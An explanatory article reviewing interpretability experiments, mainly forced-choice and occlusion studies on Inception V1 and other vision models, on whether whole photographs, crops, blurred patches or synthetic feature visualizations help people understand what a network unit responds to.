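# How Much Input People Need to Understand a Neural Network Feature

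## What people are shown when a feature is explained

An image-recognition network passes a grid of pixels through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the ones it receives, and the last layer produces a label such as "beagle". The network acquires its settings by training on large collections of labelled photographs, so nobody decides beforehand what the numbers in the middle should stand for. Interpretability research tries to work out their meaning afterwards. One of its oldest methods is to pick one element of the network, search a large image collection for the pictures that make it respond most strongly, show them to a person, and ask what they have in common.

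People usually see the whole of each picture used to explain a feature, but the feature may depend on only a small part of it. A crop or a single patch might then explain the feature as well or better. Similarly, people studying a language model often read a long excerpt to learn about a feature that may respond to only two or three words of it.

### Units, channels and receptive fields

Most of the relevant experiments use convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A layer in a CNN slides a set of small learned filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The article *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes the output as a cube of numbers, where two dimensions give the position in the image and the third gives the filter. Each cell of the cube is a neuron, and the number in it is that neuron's activation. The neurons that share a filter form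 a channel. "Unit" is a looser word for whatever element a researcher measures, such as a neuron, a channel, or a learned direction that combines many channels. A unit's feature is the input pattern it responds to.

A channel that responds strongly to photographs of dogs may respond to a dog's eye alone, or it may need the whole face. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to explain why it is hard to tell from photographs. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so the photographs that activate the channel most strongly will be much the same in either case.

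A channel has one activation per position, and to rank images a researcher needs a single number for each image. Zimmermann and colleagues take the average over all positions:

a = (1 / WH) × Σ A(x, y)

Here A(x, y) is the channel's activation at position (x, y), and W and H are the width and height of the grid of positions. Averaging affects which pictures people see. A channel that responds to fur has a high average on a picture full of fur, but an eye covers only a few positions, so it adds little to the average however well it matches. If the researcher instead ranks pictures by the highest activation at any single position, a picture with a small eye in one corner can rank first.

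The last term is the receptive field, the region of the input that can affect a given neuron. It is small in early layers and grows with depth. A neuron whose receptive field covers only part of the dog's face in a photograph cannot be responding to the whole face, but one whose receptive field covers the whole face may still respond only to the eye. When a channel is averaged over all positions, the result depends on the entire image, even if each neuron in the channel depends on a very small part of it.

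In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert examined a unit in InceptionV1, a CNN that classifies photographs. They first generated a synthetic image to activate the unit strongly. It had two eyes and downward curves, and looked like the top of a dog's head. When they generated more varied images, some had no eyes, so they concluded that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. Photographs broadly supported this, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes a similar case, a unit whose closest match among labelled categories is "cat" but which appears to respond to whiskers that point left.

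### The usual display

The standard way to present a unit is a grid of the full-size images that activate it most. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) note in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* that publications with synthetic images often show one per unit, sometimes a few, and occasionally add images that activate the unit least. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), by Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, participants saw two panels of nine photographs, with strongly activating examples on the right and contrasting ones on the left. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), crowdworkers saw the ten images that activated the neuron most. The researchers acknowledged that they did not know which strongly activating images to show, or how to show them, although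 the choice might affect their results.

Some displays add feature visualizations, the synthetic images that Olah and his co-authors used. The researcher starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Without constraints, this tends to produce fine-grained noise that activates the unit but means nothing to a person, so researchers add rules (regularisation) that favour more natural-looking pictures. They hope the images will separate what causes the activation from what merely accompanies the cause. If an eye is enough to activate the unit, for example, the image doesn't need to include a face around it. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that the added rules may also shape the picture, so that it no longer shows faithfully what activates the unit.

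Others add a heatmap, which colours each part of an image by its importance but doesn't show what the network detected there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that estimates people's ages. The heatmaps for three different faces all highlight the eye region. According to the paper's analysis, however, the network had used large irises for the child, visible whites and eyebrows for the young adult, and wrinkles for the person over sixty. The paper proposes showing example images for each unit, with everything masked except the relevant part.

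For language models, a list of text excerpts takes the place of the image grid. Active words are coloured, with stronger colour for higher activation. An online chapter also titled *Feature Visualization* mentions neurons that fire inside web addresses and others that fire at the end of a line. Researchers found these by looking through activations on training text, without synthetic examples.

Full-size images became the default way to explain a feature, though some early work showed patches instead. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) displayed the nine strongest activations of each channel as patches, next to a reconstruction of the structure in each patch that had excited the channel. One reason to show the whole image is that the network received all of it, so the recorded activation belongs to all of it. If a crop of an eye is fed back in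 alone, the activation may change. Ranking whole images also takes little computation, because one pass of a picture through the network gives the activations of every unit at once. Locating the region responsible for an activation takes more. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) did it by covering small spots of each picture in turn, which meant running about 5,000 altered copies per image. A full-size picture also keeps the surroundings, so nobody has to judge in advance whether they matter.

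### Four things that vary together

Displays differ in at least four ways, and it is easy to change several of them at once without noticing.

Extent is the share of the original input that an example shows. A 72-by-72-pixel crop of a 224-by-224-pixel picture has an extent of about 10%. An eight-word phrase from a 128-word excerpt has an extent of about 6%.

"Less input" can mean smaller examples or fewer of them, and there is no reason to expect both to have the same effect. Nine crops that each show a ninth of an image contain as many pixels as one full image. But with one large photograph of a dog, the feature could be responding to any part of the dog, while nine small patches from nine dogs may leave only the eye as a possibility.

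Contrasting examples, which activate the unit weakly or not at all, help people rule out incorrect descriptions of it. If the dog channel doesn't activate on photographs of cats, "animal face" is too broad.

Finally, an explanation can mark the active region with a heatmap, an outline, coloured words, or a blur over everything else. Marking can leave the whole input in view.

The table shows how some published displays combine the four.

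| Study | Extent | Strong examples per unit | Contrasting examples | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeiler and Fergus | Patch | 9 | None | Reconstruction beside each patch |
| Zhou and colleagues | Segment of the image | 60 | 3, as a check on attention | The segmentation itself |
| Borowski and colleagues | Whole image | 1 or 9 | With and without | None |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, blurred condition | Whole frame, one patch sharp | 9 | None | Blur outside the patch |
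| Colin and colleagues | Whole image | 9 | 9 | None |

No two rows differ only in how much of the input people see, so comparing scores between these studies could not isolate its effect. Cropping makes the problem worse because removing the rest of the picture always shows people where to look as well. If people did better with crops than with whole photographs, the reason might be the smaller view or the hint about location.

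### Why smaller examples might help, and why they might not

The argument for smaller examples starts from how little of an image many neurons use. The receptive field calculated from a network's design is only an upper limit on the region that can affect a neuron. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found that influence within this field approaches a bell curve, so the region that matters in practice is a fraction of the theoretical one. Zhou and colleagues measured something similar in a scene-recognition network, where neurons in a late layer had theoretical receptive fields 195 pixels wide and measured ones of about 72, roughly a seventh of the area. Anything outside the measured region barely affects the neuron. A person looking at the whole photograph has no way to know this and must search nine busy pictures for whatever they share.

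People also bring their own idea of what a photograph is about. Zeiler and Fergus describe a channel whose strongest patches seemed to have little in common. Their reconstructions showed that it responded to the grass in the background, not to the foreground objects. Irrelevant material got in the way here, but the case only partly supports using smaller examples, because the images were already cropped to patches and were still misleading. The reconstructions helped by showing which structure inside each patch mattered.

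However, context may be part of the feature. Achtibat and colleagues found a channel that they label "animal on branch". For a photograph of a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird, they traced the channel's response to earlier channels for feathers and threads and to others for horizontal wood. If the examples were cropped to the bird, with no branch visible, a person would reasonably answer "colourful feathers".

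The same thing can happen with the dog if the channel needs the whole face but the localisation method returns a tight box around the eye, where the activation peaks. Nine crops of eyes would then be convincing but misleading evidence that the channel detects eyes. A whole photograph would at least include the face. One safeguard is to run the crops through the network and check whether the channel still activates. However, a crop that is enough for the network may still be too little for a person, because a few dozen pixels of eye can look like a dark blob.

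Both sides have real examples, but they concern different units, so the best amount of input to show probably depends on the unit. Experiments are needed to measure how often context matters and how much people gain or lose on average from seeing it.

### What counts as understanding

Researchers have used several tests of whether a person understands a unit. Colin and colleagues count a unit as interpretable to the extent that people can recognise a common visual pattern in the images that activate it most strongly and generalise that pattern to new images. This is a useful working definition, but it doesn't require people to know what causes the unit to activate.

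The most common test is forward simulation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define it for whole models as a task in which a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For a single unit, the person sees a set of reference examples as the explanation and predicts the unit's activation on a new input, called a query. Queries must differ from the reference examples, because otherwise people could answer from memory. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, note that three earlier studies used the same items for explaining and testing.

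A harder test is whether people understand how changing an input affects the output. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose showing a person an input and its output and asking what would have to change to produce a different output. Such open answers are laborious to collect and score, so Hase and Bansal made the edits themselves and asked people to predict the model's behaviour on the edited input. Zimmermann and colleagues simplified the task further for units. Their participants saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the copy that would still activate the unit more strongly.

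In the third kind of test, people put what they see into words. Zhou and colleagues had workers name the theme of 60 segmented images, mark those that did not fit, and assign the theme to one of six levels, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. In *VITAL* (2025), a study of feature visualizations with 58 participants, one task was to describe a synthetic image in a word or short phrase. Crowdworkers in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* had the easier task of rating, from 1 to 5, whether a ready-made description fitted most of the ten images. A description can get full marks because it fits every image shown and still be wrong about the unit, as "dog" would for our channel.

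A study can combine the tests. In the user study of *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants first saw five strongly activating images with activation scores printed over the patches, and stated the concept in their own words. They then marked patches of ten new images as low, medium or high, giving 16 scores per image. This kind of test can distinguish people who think the unit responds to eyes from people who think it responds to faces, because the first group will mark fewer patches. The test is also slow, taking participants an average of 25 minutes for two units.

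### The forced-choice task

Most of the evidence on image units comes from a quicker format. In a forced-choice task, a person studies the reference examples and then sees two queries, one of which activates the unit more than the other. The person must pick that one, and "don't know" is not an option. Borowski and colleagues also had participants state their confidence on a three-point scale. No knowledge of neural networks is necessary. Zimmermann and colleagues simply told people that a machine "favoured" some images and asked which of the two it would favour more. (Doshi-Velez and Kim use "binary forced choice" for something else, a choice between two explanations according to their quality.)

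Someone who guesses will be right half the time, so scores start at 50% and look more impressive than they are. If a person knows the answer on a share k of the trials and guesses on the rest, their expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the accuracy minus one. A score of 75% corresponds to knowing half the answers, and 60% to knowing a fifth. This is a crude estimate because it assumes that people either know or guess, and a hunch is somewhere in between.

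Fifty per cent may also be too low a baseline, because people can sometimes pick the right query without reference examples, for instance by assuming that units respond to the main object in a picture. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore included a group who saw no examples. The difference in accuracy between this group and those who saw examples measures how much the examples help.

The difficulty of the task also depends on the queries. Borowski and colleagues took theirs from the highest and lowest activations of each unit because they wanted to know the best performance people could reach. For the dog channel, the pair might be a portrait of a spaniel and a photograph of a lorry. Someone who thinks the channel responds to eyes and someone who thinks it responds to faces will both choose the spaniel. The occlusion version can distinguish between them. If the eye is covered in one copy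 and the muzzle in the other, the person who thinks it responds to eyes has a clear answer, while the person who thinks it responds to faces has to judge which covered part matters more.

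## One example or nine: the Inception V1 experiments

Borowski and colleagues ran the forced-choice task in two laboratory experiments, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2021. They mainly wanted to know whether feature visualizations help people more than ordinary photographs do. In the second experiment, they also varied the number of reference examples and showed them with and without contrasting examples.

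### How they built a trial

The network was Inception V1, which Olah and his co-authors had used for their feature visualizations. It was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Inception V1 has nine modules in sequence, each with four parallel branches that process the same input. In the first experiment, Borowski and colleagues sampled channels from every module and every branch because they wanted a result about the whole network, not just a few units with striking visualizations.

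For each channel, the researchers ranked the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set by average activation. They took both references and queries from the two ends of this ranking. For a trial with nine strong references and one strong query, they planned to split the top 200 photographs into ten bins by rank and take one from each, so that different participants would see different pictures that were about equally extreme. A programming error narrowed the pool to the top 110, and the strong query came from ranks 91 to 110. The error probably made little difference, since rank 110 out of 50,000 is still in the top quarter of one per cent.

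Inception V1 replaces negative activations with zero before passing them on, but the researchers measured the channels before that step. The lowest-ranked photographs were therefore the ones that pushed a channel's value furthest below zero, not simply photographs without the feature. For one channel in an early layer, the highest-ranked photographs had stripes in one direction and the lowest-ranked had stripes in the other.

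Participants saw the strong references on the right of the screen, the contrasting ones on the left and the two queries in the middle. They had unlimited time and learned after each trial whether they had chosen correctly. On their project page, Borowski and colleagues simplify the question to which query looks more like the pictures on the right. People can answer that by comparing how the images look, including what kind of object they show, without forming any theory of the unit.

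### Photographs against synthetic images

Ten people familiar with CNNs took part in Experiment I, which covered 45 channels. The researchers drew 36 of these at random and chose the other nine because they looked easy to interpret. In two conditions, each display had nine strong and nine contrasting references, either all photographs or all feature visualizations. A third condition had no references.

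Participants chose correctly in 92% (± 2) of trials with photographs and 82% (± 4) with feature visualizations, where the margins are two standard errors. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. Without references they scored close to 50%, so nearly all of the performance above chance came from the references.

The queries were photographs too, which favours photographic references. The researchers defend this choice by saying that people want explanations of how units behave on natural inputs, which seems right for their purpose. They found that the synthetic images activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, so a stronger activation doesn't make a better explanation. When they stopped the optimisation early to match the photographs' activations, the images had little contrast and hardly resembled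 anything meaningful.

These experiments don't show whether smaller examples are worse, because neither included crops, which would remove irrelevant material and still look like photographs. Feature visualizations are supposed to contain only what matters to the unit, and they did worse than photographs full of irrelevant material. But they also look strange, which may explain the result. Several participants in the study found them exhausting to interpret.

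### From one reference to eighteen

Experiment II had 23 participants, 10 of whom were familiar with CNNs. It used 80 channels from five of the nine modules. The four displays showed one or nine strong references, either alone or with an equal number of contrasting references. For each display, every participant did 20 trials with photographs and 20 with synthetic images.

| References shown | Accuracy with photographs | Accuracy with synthetic images |
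|---|---|---|
| 1 strong | 73% (± 4) | 64% (± 5) |
| 1 strong and 1 contrasting | Above 73% | Above 64% |
| 9 strong | Above 73% | Above 64% |
| 9 strong and 9 contrasting | 91% (± 3) | 72% (± 4) |

Borowski and colleagues give exact percentages for the smallest and largest displays and plot the two in between as bars. Their abstract has 65% where the table has 64%. They report that accuracy improved with a larger number of strong references and with contrasting ones, and that it was higher with photographs than with synthetic images in all four displays. Experts and lay participants did about equally well.

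If people either know the answer or guess, scoring 73% with one photograph means they knew it in 46% of trials, and scoring 91% with eighteen means they knew it in 82%. By this measure, one photograph helped more than half as much as eighteen. This assumes people would score 50% without any references, which is reasonable given Experiment I, although Experiment II didn't measure it again.

The other seventeen photographs together added 18 percentage points. The figures don't show how much of this came from the eight extra strong examples and how much from the nine contrasting ones. They also don't show whether nine examples helped more than eight, because the experiments tested only one and nine. The researchers had chosen nine as the default after participants in pilot experiments preferred it to four, but that doesn't mean people perform better with nine.

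The published procedure also sampled the trials slightly differently. Trials with one reference used two bins of 20 photographs instead of ten bins, so their strong queries came from the top 40 photographs. If anything, this made the one-reference trials slightly easier, so the real benefit of more references may be a little larger than 18 points.

With the same display of nine strong and nine contrasting synthetic images, accuracy fell from 82% in Experiment I to 72% in Experiment II, while accuracy with photographs hardly changed. The second experiment used different participants and mostly different channels. A ten-point gap between two experiments by the same team with the same display is a reason to be careful with small differences between studies.

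### Accuracy as sensitivity

Improvements in percentage accuracy are hard to compare because accuracy cannot go above 100% and gains become harder near the top. Perception researchers often convert percentages to a measure called sensitivity, written d′.

The conversion rests on a simple model. Each query gives the participant an impression of how well it matches the references. Impressions vary from trial to trial along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the impression from the correct query is higher by d′ on average. The participant picks the query with the higher impression. The difference between two such impressions has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the two sources of variation add up. The participant is right whenever the difference is above zero, which happens with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies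 below x. Solving for d′ gives

d′ = √2 × z(p)

where p is the proportion correct and z is the inverse of Φ. A score of 50% gives a d′ of zero.

For one photograph, z(0.73) is about 0.61, so d′ is about 0.87. For nine strong and nine contrasting photographs, z(0.91) is about 1.34, so d′ is about 1.90. Sensitivity more than doubled, and the margins of error do not overlap. The range of 69% to 77% corresponds to a d′ of 0.70 to 1.04, and 88% to 94% corresponds to a d′ of 1.66 to 2.20.

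For synthetic images, d′ rose from 0.51 to 0.82. The larger display helped about twice as much with photographs as with synthetic images when measured in percentage points (18 against 8), and about three times as much when measured in d′ (1.03 against 0.32).

These d′ values are approximate because Borowski and colleagues report proportions correct rather than d′, and an average over many channels can hide large differences. If participants were always right on half the channels and guessed on the other half, they would average 75% correct. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95, which would not describe their performance on either half.

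The channels differed a lot. For one channel in the last module of Experiment I, only four of ten participants answered correctly with nine strong and nine contrasting photographs, while nine of ten did with synthetic images. For another channel, participants did better with photographs. Ten answers per channel is very little data, but the researchers thought that the hard channels had unusually varied reference images. For such a channel, more examples may just add variety.

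### What the contrasting examples contribute

The researchers varied the display because of what participants told them after Experiment I. Three participants stressed that the contrasting images were important to their decisions. A few said they looked for the query that resembled the contrasting images and then chose the other one.

This strategy works well in the experiment, so the results may exaggerate how much contrasting examples teach people about a unit. The weaker query came from the same end of the ranking as the contrasting references, so participants could see from those references what the wrong answer would look like. Someone who has seen nine pictures with vertical stripes can reject a query with vertical stripes while knowing little about what the unit responds to. Most images a network receives are at neither end of the ranking, so elimination would help much less with them.

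The choice of contrasting examples also matters. The lowest-ranked images are unlikely to include near misses, such as cat faces for a dog-face channel, because they are the images that suppress the channel most. The experiment shows that opposite examples help people tell opposites apart. It didn't test near misses, which could be more useful for finding the limits of a feature.

Contrasting examples can also be confusing. For one channel, the strong synthetic images seemed to contain eyes and earthy colours, and the contrasting ones eyes and limb-like shapes. The correct query was a frog, which could reasonably match either set. Eight of ten participants still chose it with synthetic references, and nine of ten did with photographs. The researchers suspected that this channel responded mainly to very small parts such as eyes. If so, most people could answer correctly even when the feature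 was a small part of full-size photographs, at least when they had eighteen of them.

### Number varied, but extent did not

These experiments used only full-size photographs, so the gain from 73% to 91% is evidence about the number of examples and the use of contrasts. It doesn't show how much of each photograph people needed.

More photographs may have helped for either of two reasons, which lead to different predictions about crops. The first is that they help people rule out irrelevant content. If the first photograph shows a dog on a lawn, eight more without grass rule out the grass. A crop could also remove some of the irrelevant content, so one good crop might be as useful as several photographs. The second is that nine photographs show how much a feature can vary in colour, angle and size and still activate the unit. A single crop can't show that, however well chosen, so if variety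 is the reason, people would need several crops.

Both explanations are probably partly true. An experiment could separate them by showing people either one or nine examples, as whole photographs or as crops. If extra examples mainly help by ruling out irrelevant content, going from one to nine should help less with crops than with whole photographs.

The queries also had extreme activations, and Borowski and colleagues warn that results may differ for less extreme ones. One photograph may be enough to tell the images with the highest activations from those with the lowest, but far too little to tell apart the images in between.

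### The same task on nine networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the protocol outside the laboratory to test whether units in nine vision models had become easier to understand as models and training sets grew. The smallest model was Inception V1, which they call GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters. The largest was ConvNeXt-B, a 2022 design with 89 million. Some models were trained on about a million ImageNet pictures and others on 400 million pictures from the web. The set also included two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and a network trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs.

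The researchers selected 84 units at random from each model and recruited crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers saw the full display, with nine strong and nine contrasting references. Each worker did 40 real trials, plus five with obvious answers to check attention, and each unit received 30 answers per type of reference. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses and kept 76,000 after excluding people who failed the attention checks, rushed, or took part more than once.

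With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for all nine models. Most differences between models were not statistically significant, and the more recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, did slightly worse than Inception V1. Photographs gave higher accuracy than feature visualizations for all seven models on which the researchers tested both.

Eighty per cent corresponds to a d′ of about 1.19, well below the 1.90 from the laboratory with the same number of references. The later study used crowdworkers, photographs from ImageNet's training set and, in most models, other types of layer, any of which might help explain the gap. Its result does mean that people don't generally score 91% with nine strong and nine contrasting photographs.

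Zimmermann and colleagues also tried to predict which units people would find easy. They suspected a unit would be easier if its activation was concentrated in one part of the image, where a person might spot the cause. They measured the local contrast of each unit's activations across the image and found no reliable relationship with accuracy (correlations ranged from −0.24 to 0.14 across models). This is weak evidence about crops, because the measure was averaged over ordinary validation images, not the references people saw. Still, it doesn't support the idea that crops would help mainly for units with concentrated activations.

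All nine networks are old by the standards of 2026, and most were image classifiers of modest size. The researchers also tested elements of each network one at a time, so their results don't cover learned directions that combine many channels. They estimated that testing the roughly 7,000 units of Inception V1 with human participants would cost about 25,000 dollars. A group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems has since developed an automated measure to replace the participants.

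### Less extreme queries

The most important result for judging the earlier scores came from harder versions of the task. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same references but chose less extreme queries for two of the models, a standard ResNet-50 and a version trained on the 400 million web pictures. The strong queries came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, whereas in the original task they ranked within about the top 200 of more than a million photographs.

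Accuracy with photographs fell sharply at the 99th percentile, which the researchers considered only slightly harder, and fell further at the levels beyond it. Accuracy with feature visualizations was already close to chance at the 99th percentile, and the researchers didn't test them at the harder levels.

The change was bigger than "slight" suggests, because with a million photographs the 99th percentile is around rank 10,000. But an image at that rank still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of images do. Anyone who uses reference examples to understand what a unit does in practice would want to recognise such images, and eighteen full-size photographs were often not enough for that.

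The harder task would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at the very top of its range and something else further down, because the references would show the first and the queries would test the second. Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this by plotting the activations of 15 units. The curves tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top that might indicate a second kind of behaviour.

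That check is only partly reassuring. The 15 units came from Inception V1, while the harder task used the other two networks. A unit could also produce a smooth curve while responding to unrelated things, for example strongly to cat faces and a little less strongly to car bonnets. Testing for this would mean looking at what the images at each activation level contain, or taking the references from the same level as the queries. The researchers did neither, so their result shows only that the most strongly activating photographs explain moderate activations poorly. Moderately activating photographs might explain them better.

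Units that were easy with extreme queries did not reliably stay easy with moderate ones, and the size of the drop had little to do with how well people did on the extreme queries. Two displays could therefore score equally well on extreme queries even if one explained the unit much better, so comparing crops with full-size photographs requires moderate queries as well.

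## One sharp patch in a blurred image

The 2021 occlusion study by Zimmermann and colleagues came closer to testing how much of each photograph people need than the experiments with one or nine whole photographs. In one of its five conditions, the researchers blurred each reference photograph except for the patch that most affected the unit. People did about as well with these pictures as with ordinary photographs. One patch per photograph may be enough, or the test may not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference.

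### Parts that always appear together

More photographs of dogs can rule out the lawn as what the feature responds to, but they can't show whether it responds to the eye or the whole face, because every portrait includes both.

Chris Olah and his co-authors used this argument in *Feature Visualization* to justify generating synthetic images. They captioned three units with questions that readers can't answer from photographs alone: "Baseball—or stripes?", "Animal faces—or snouts?" and "Clouds—or fluffiness?".

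The earlier forced-choice experiments used query images as different as a spaniel and a lorry, so they could not answer such questions. On their project page, Zimmermann and colleagues thank reviewers and commenters on that work, including Olah, for prompting the new study. The new study is based on the idea that anyone who knows what causes an activation can predict how covering part of the image will change it.

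### What a participant saw

Each trial showed nine strongly activating reference photographs on the left of the screen, with no contrasting examples, and another strongly activating photograph on the right. Participants chose between two copies of the right-hand photograph, shown below it, each with a square over a different part. They rated their confidence from 1 to 3.

The square measured 90 by 90 pixels, which was 40% of the image's side length and about 16% of its area. The researchers filled it with the average colour of the pixels underneath. They compared the unit's activation for every possible position of the square, then used the copy with the highest activation as the right answer and the copy with the lowest as the wrong one.

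Both queries come from the same photograph, so recognising the kind of object in it doesn't help people choose between them. Zimmermann and colleagues also checked that the references rarely had the same ImageNet label as the query.

However, this way of placing the squares often fails to distinguish a person who thinks the unit responds to eyes from one who thinks it responds to faces. For the dog unit, the most harmful position might be over the eye and the least harmful would probably be over the lawn, so both people would pick the copy with the covered lawn. To tell them apart, the second square would have to cover another part of the face, such as the muzzle, and the procedure doesn't ensure that.

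A grey-brown square is also unusual in a photograph, so the network might have reacted to the square itself. The researchers compared the network's five most likely labels before and after covering part of each image and found agreement for 97.8% of the images. This is reassuring about the network as a whole, but a single channel can change a lot while the final labels stay the same.

### Five kinds of reference

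The study used Inception V1 again, with 18 of the units from the first laboratory experiment. They came from nine layers and two of the four branches in each layer. Participants saw one of five sets of references:

- nine synthetic images, made with Olah's method;
- nine photographs from ImageNet, ranked just below the ones used as queries;
- a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images;
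- the same nine photographs with everything blurred except one patch;
- no references at all.

For the blurred set, the researchers kept one patch of each image sharp. The patch was the same size as the covering square, and they placed it where the partly blurred image activated the unit most. It therefore marks the region that best preserves the activation when the rest of the image loses its detail. In the queries, the square in the wrong answer instead covers the region whose loss reduces the activation most. The two regions will often coincide, but they can differ. If a dog's two eyes are far apart in the picture and either is enough for the unit, covering one may reduce the activation only a little, while keeping one sharp preserves it well.

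The researchers used a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, giving the nearest pixels the most weight. The averaging window was 21 pixels wide, a little under a tenth of the image's width. They chose this strength so that people could get a general impression of the picture without recognising details.

The participants were 323 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and two experts, who were the study's first authors. Each crowdworker saw only one kind of reference, and the main results use data from 50 people per condition who passed all the quality checks. Among other things, they had to answer a block of four practice trials perfectly within five attempts, get at least two of three obvious trials right and spend long enough on the instructions. After the practice, they did one real trial for each of the 18 units, without being told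 whether they were right.

Giving each person one condition makes it easy for other researchers to add a new kind of reference later, but differences between people add noise to every comparison between conditions. In the earlier laboratory work, each participant saw both photographs and synthetic images, so the researchers could compare the two within the same person.

### Small gains from any reference

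| References | Crowdworkers' accuracy | Experts' accuracy | Crowdworkers' time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (± 3) | 62% (± 3) | 3.9 s (± 0.5) |
| Synthetic images | 67% (± 4) | 69% (± 5) | 7.1 s (± 1.1) |
| Photographs | 67% (± 3) | 73% (± 3) | 6.1 s (± 1.0) |
| Mixture | 67% (± 3) | 68% (± 4) | 7.8 s (± 1.0) |
| Blurred photographs | 66% (± 3) | 70% (± 4) | 9.0 s (± 1.3) |

The margins are two standard errors. (The paper's abstract gives 68% for synthetic images, but its results section gives 67%.) Only the group without references differed significantly from the others. Assuming people either knew the answer or guessed, the nine reference pictures raised the share of answers they knew from 20% to 34%, a small gain of about one extra trial in seven.

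The experts scored between 1 and 6 points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness among the crowdworkers can't explain much of the low accuracy. The experts scored 3 points lower with blurred photographs than with whole ones, even though they did the blurred condition last, after seeing the same queries several times, so any benefit from practice would have favoured it. These results give no sign that pointing out the patch helped, but with only two people and margins of 3 or 4 points, they don't show that blurring did harm.

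People took longest on the blurred photographs, nearly three seconds more per trial than on ordinary ones. This is surprising, because the sharp patch showed them where to look and should have saved time. Unfamiliar pictures may take longer to make sense of, since people were also slower with the synthetic images and the mixture than with ordinary photographs.

Participants who saw blurred reference photographs also agreed with each other slightly less than those who saw unblurred ones. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree, was 0.24 (± 0.05) for the blurred photographs and 0.33 (± 0.05) for the unblurred ones. The margins overlap, so the drop may not be real, but agreement should have risen if the sharp patches had made the feature obvious.

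### What people can guess from the queries

A score of 60% without references means the queries alone contain clues to the answer. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated how well a person would score if they ignored the references and followed a simple rule.

| Rule for choosing a copy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The square is further from the centre | 49% |
| The square hides less of the main object | 63% |
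| The square hides a patch with less contrast | 63% |
| The square hides a patch that people are less likely to look at | 61% |

For the last rule, they used DeepGaze IIE, a model that predicts where people look in a picture. For the main-object rule, three of the researchers judged all 180 pairs of queries by eye. The calculation used random choices for the 58 pairs where they couldn't agree on a main object or weren't confident there was one.

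The 63% is the average of the three researchers' separate scores. When Zimmermann and colleagues used the three researchers' majority vote instead, the main-object rule scored 70% (± 2), above the crowdworkers' average in every condition. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a vote of three has an advantage over one person. Even so, a rule that uses no information about the unit did about as well as people who studied nine references.

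People seem to have used something like these rules even when they had references. The choices of participants who saw whole photographs agreed more with the DeepGaze rule (kappa of 0.40) than with each other. For participants who saw blurred photographs, kappa with the rule was 0.33. A high score on a trial may therefore reflect what people find eye-catching, so only trials where the eye-catching choice is wrong can show whether the references help.

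People who saw blurred photographs may have relied slightly less on habit than people who saw whole ones. Their choices agreed less with those of the no-reference group (0.18, compared with 0.25). But random mistakes also lower agreement, and if people did rely less on habit, it didn't make them more accurate.

### Was one sharp patch enough?

Blurring removed the fine detail from 84% of every reference photograph, and accuracy fell from 67% to 66%. The encouraging interpretation is that people didn't need the detail outside the patch to understand these units, because removing it should otherwise have lowered accuracy more.

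The study could easily have missed such a loss. Each group's score has a margin of error of about 3 points, which gives a margin of about 4 for the difference between them. By this rough calculation from the published margins, blurred photographs could plausibly be anywhere from 5 points worse than whole ones to 3 points better. Whole photographs added only 7 points, so blurring could remove most of their benefit or increase it by almost half. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that the two displays are equally good.

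Another result also suggests that the test was insensitive. Before the occlusion study, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the earlier comparison of photographs and synthetic images with 130 crowdworkers per condition. Crowdworkers scored 84% (± 3) with photographs and 65% (± 3) with synthetic images, a difference of 19 points. On the occlusion task, crowdworkers scored 67% with either kind of reference.

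Four quite different displays all scored within a point of each other, and the simplest explanation is that the score depended mostly on the queries. Photographs may instead have lost their advantage over synthetic images because the occlusion task stops people from matching photographs to photographs by general appearance, as they could on the old task. In that case, the two kinds of image might be equally useful for finding the important part.

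Accuracy varied a lot between units. People did very well on one unit in the eighth layer, which seems to respond to something yellow and black, but on most units they were close to chance or just above it, and on one they were clearly below chance. For most units, accuracy was similar across the five conditions. People also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. Although the researchers had picked the most extreme positions, some pairs differed much less than others, and a small difference is hard to predict however good the references are. Trials like that make the scores for all the displays more similar.

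### A harder version of the same task

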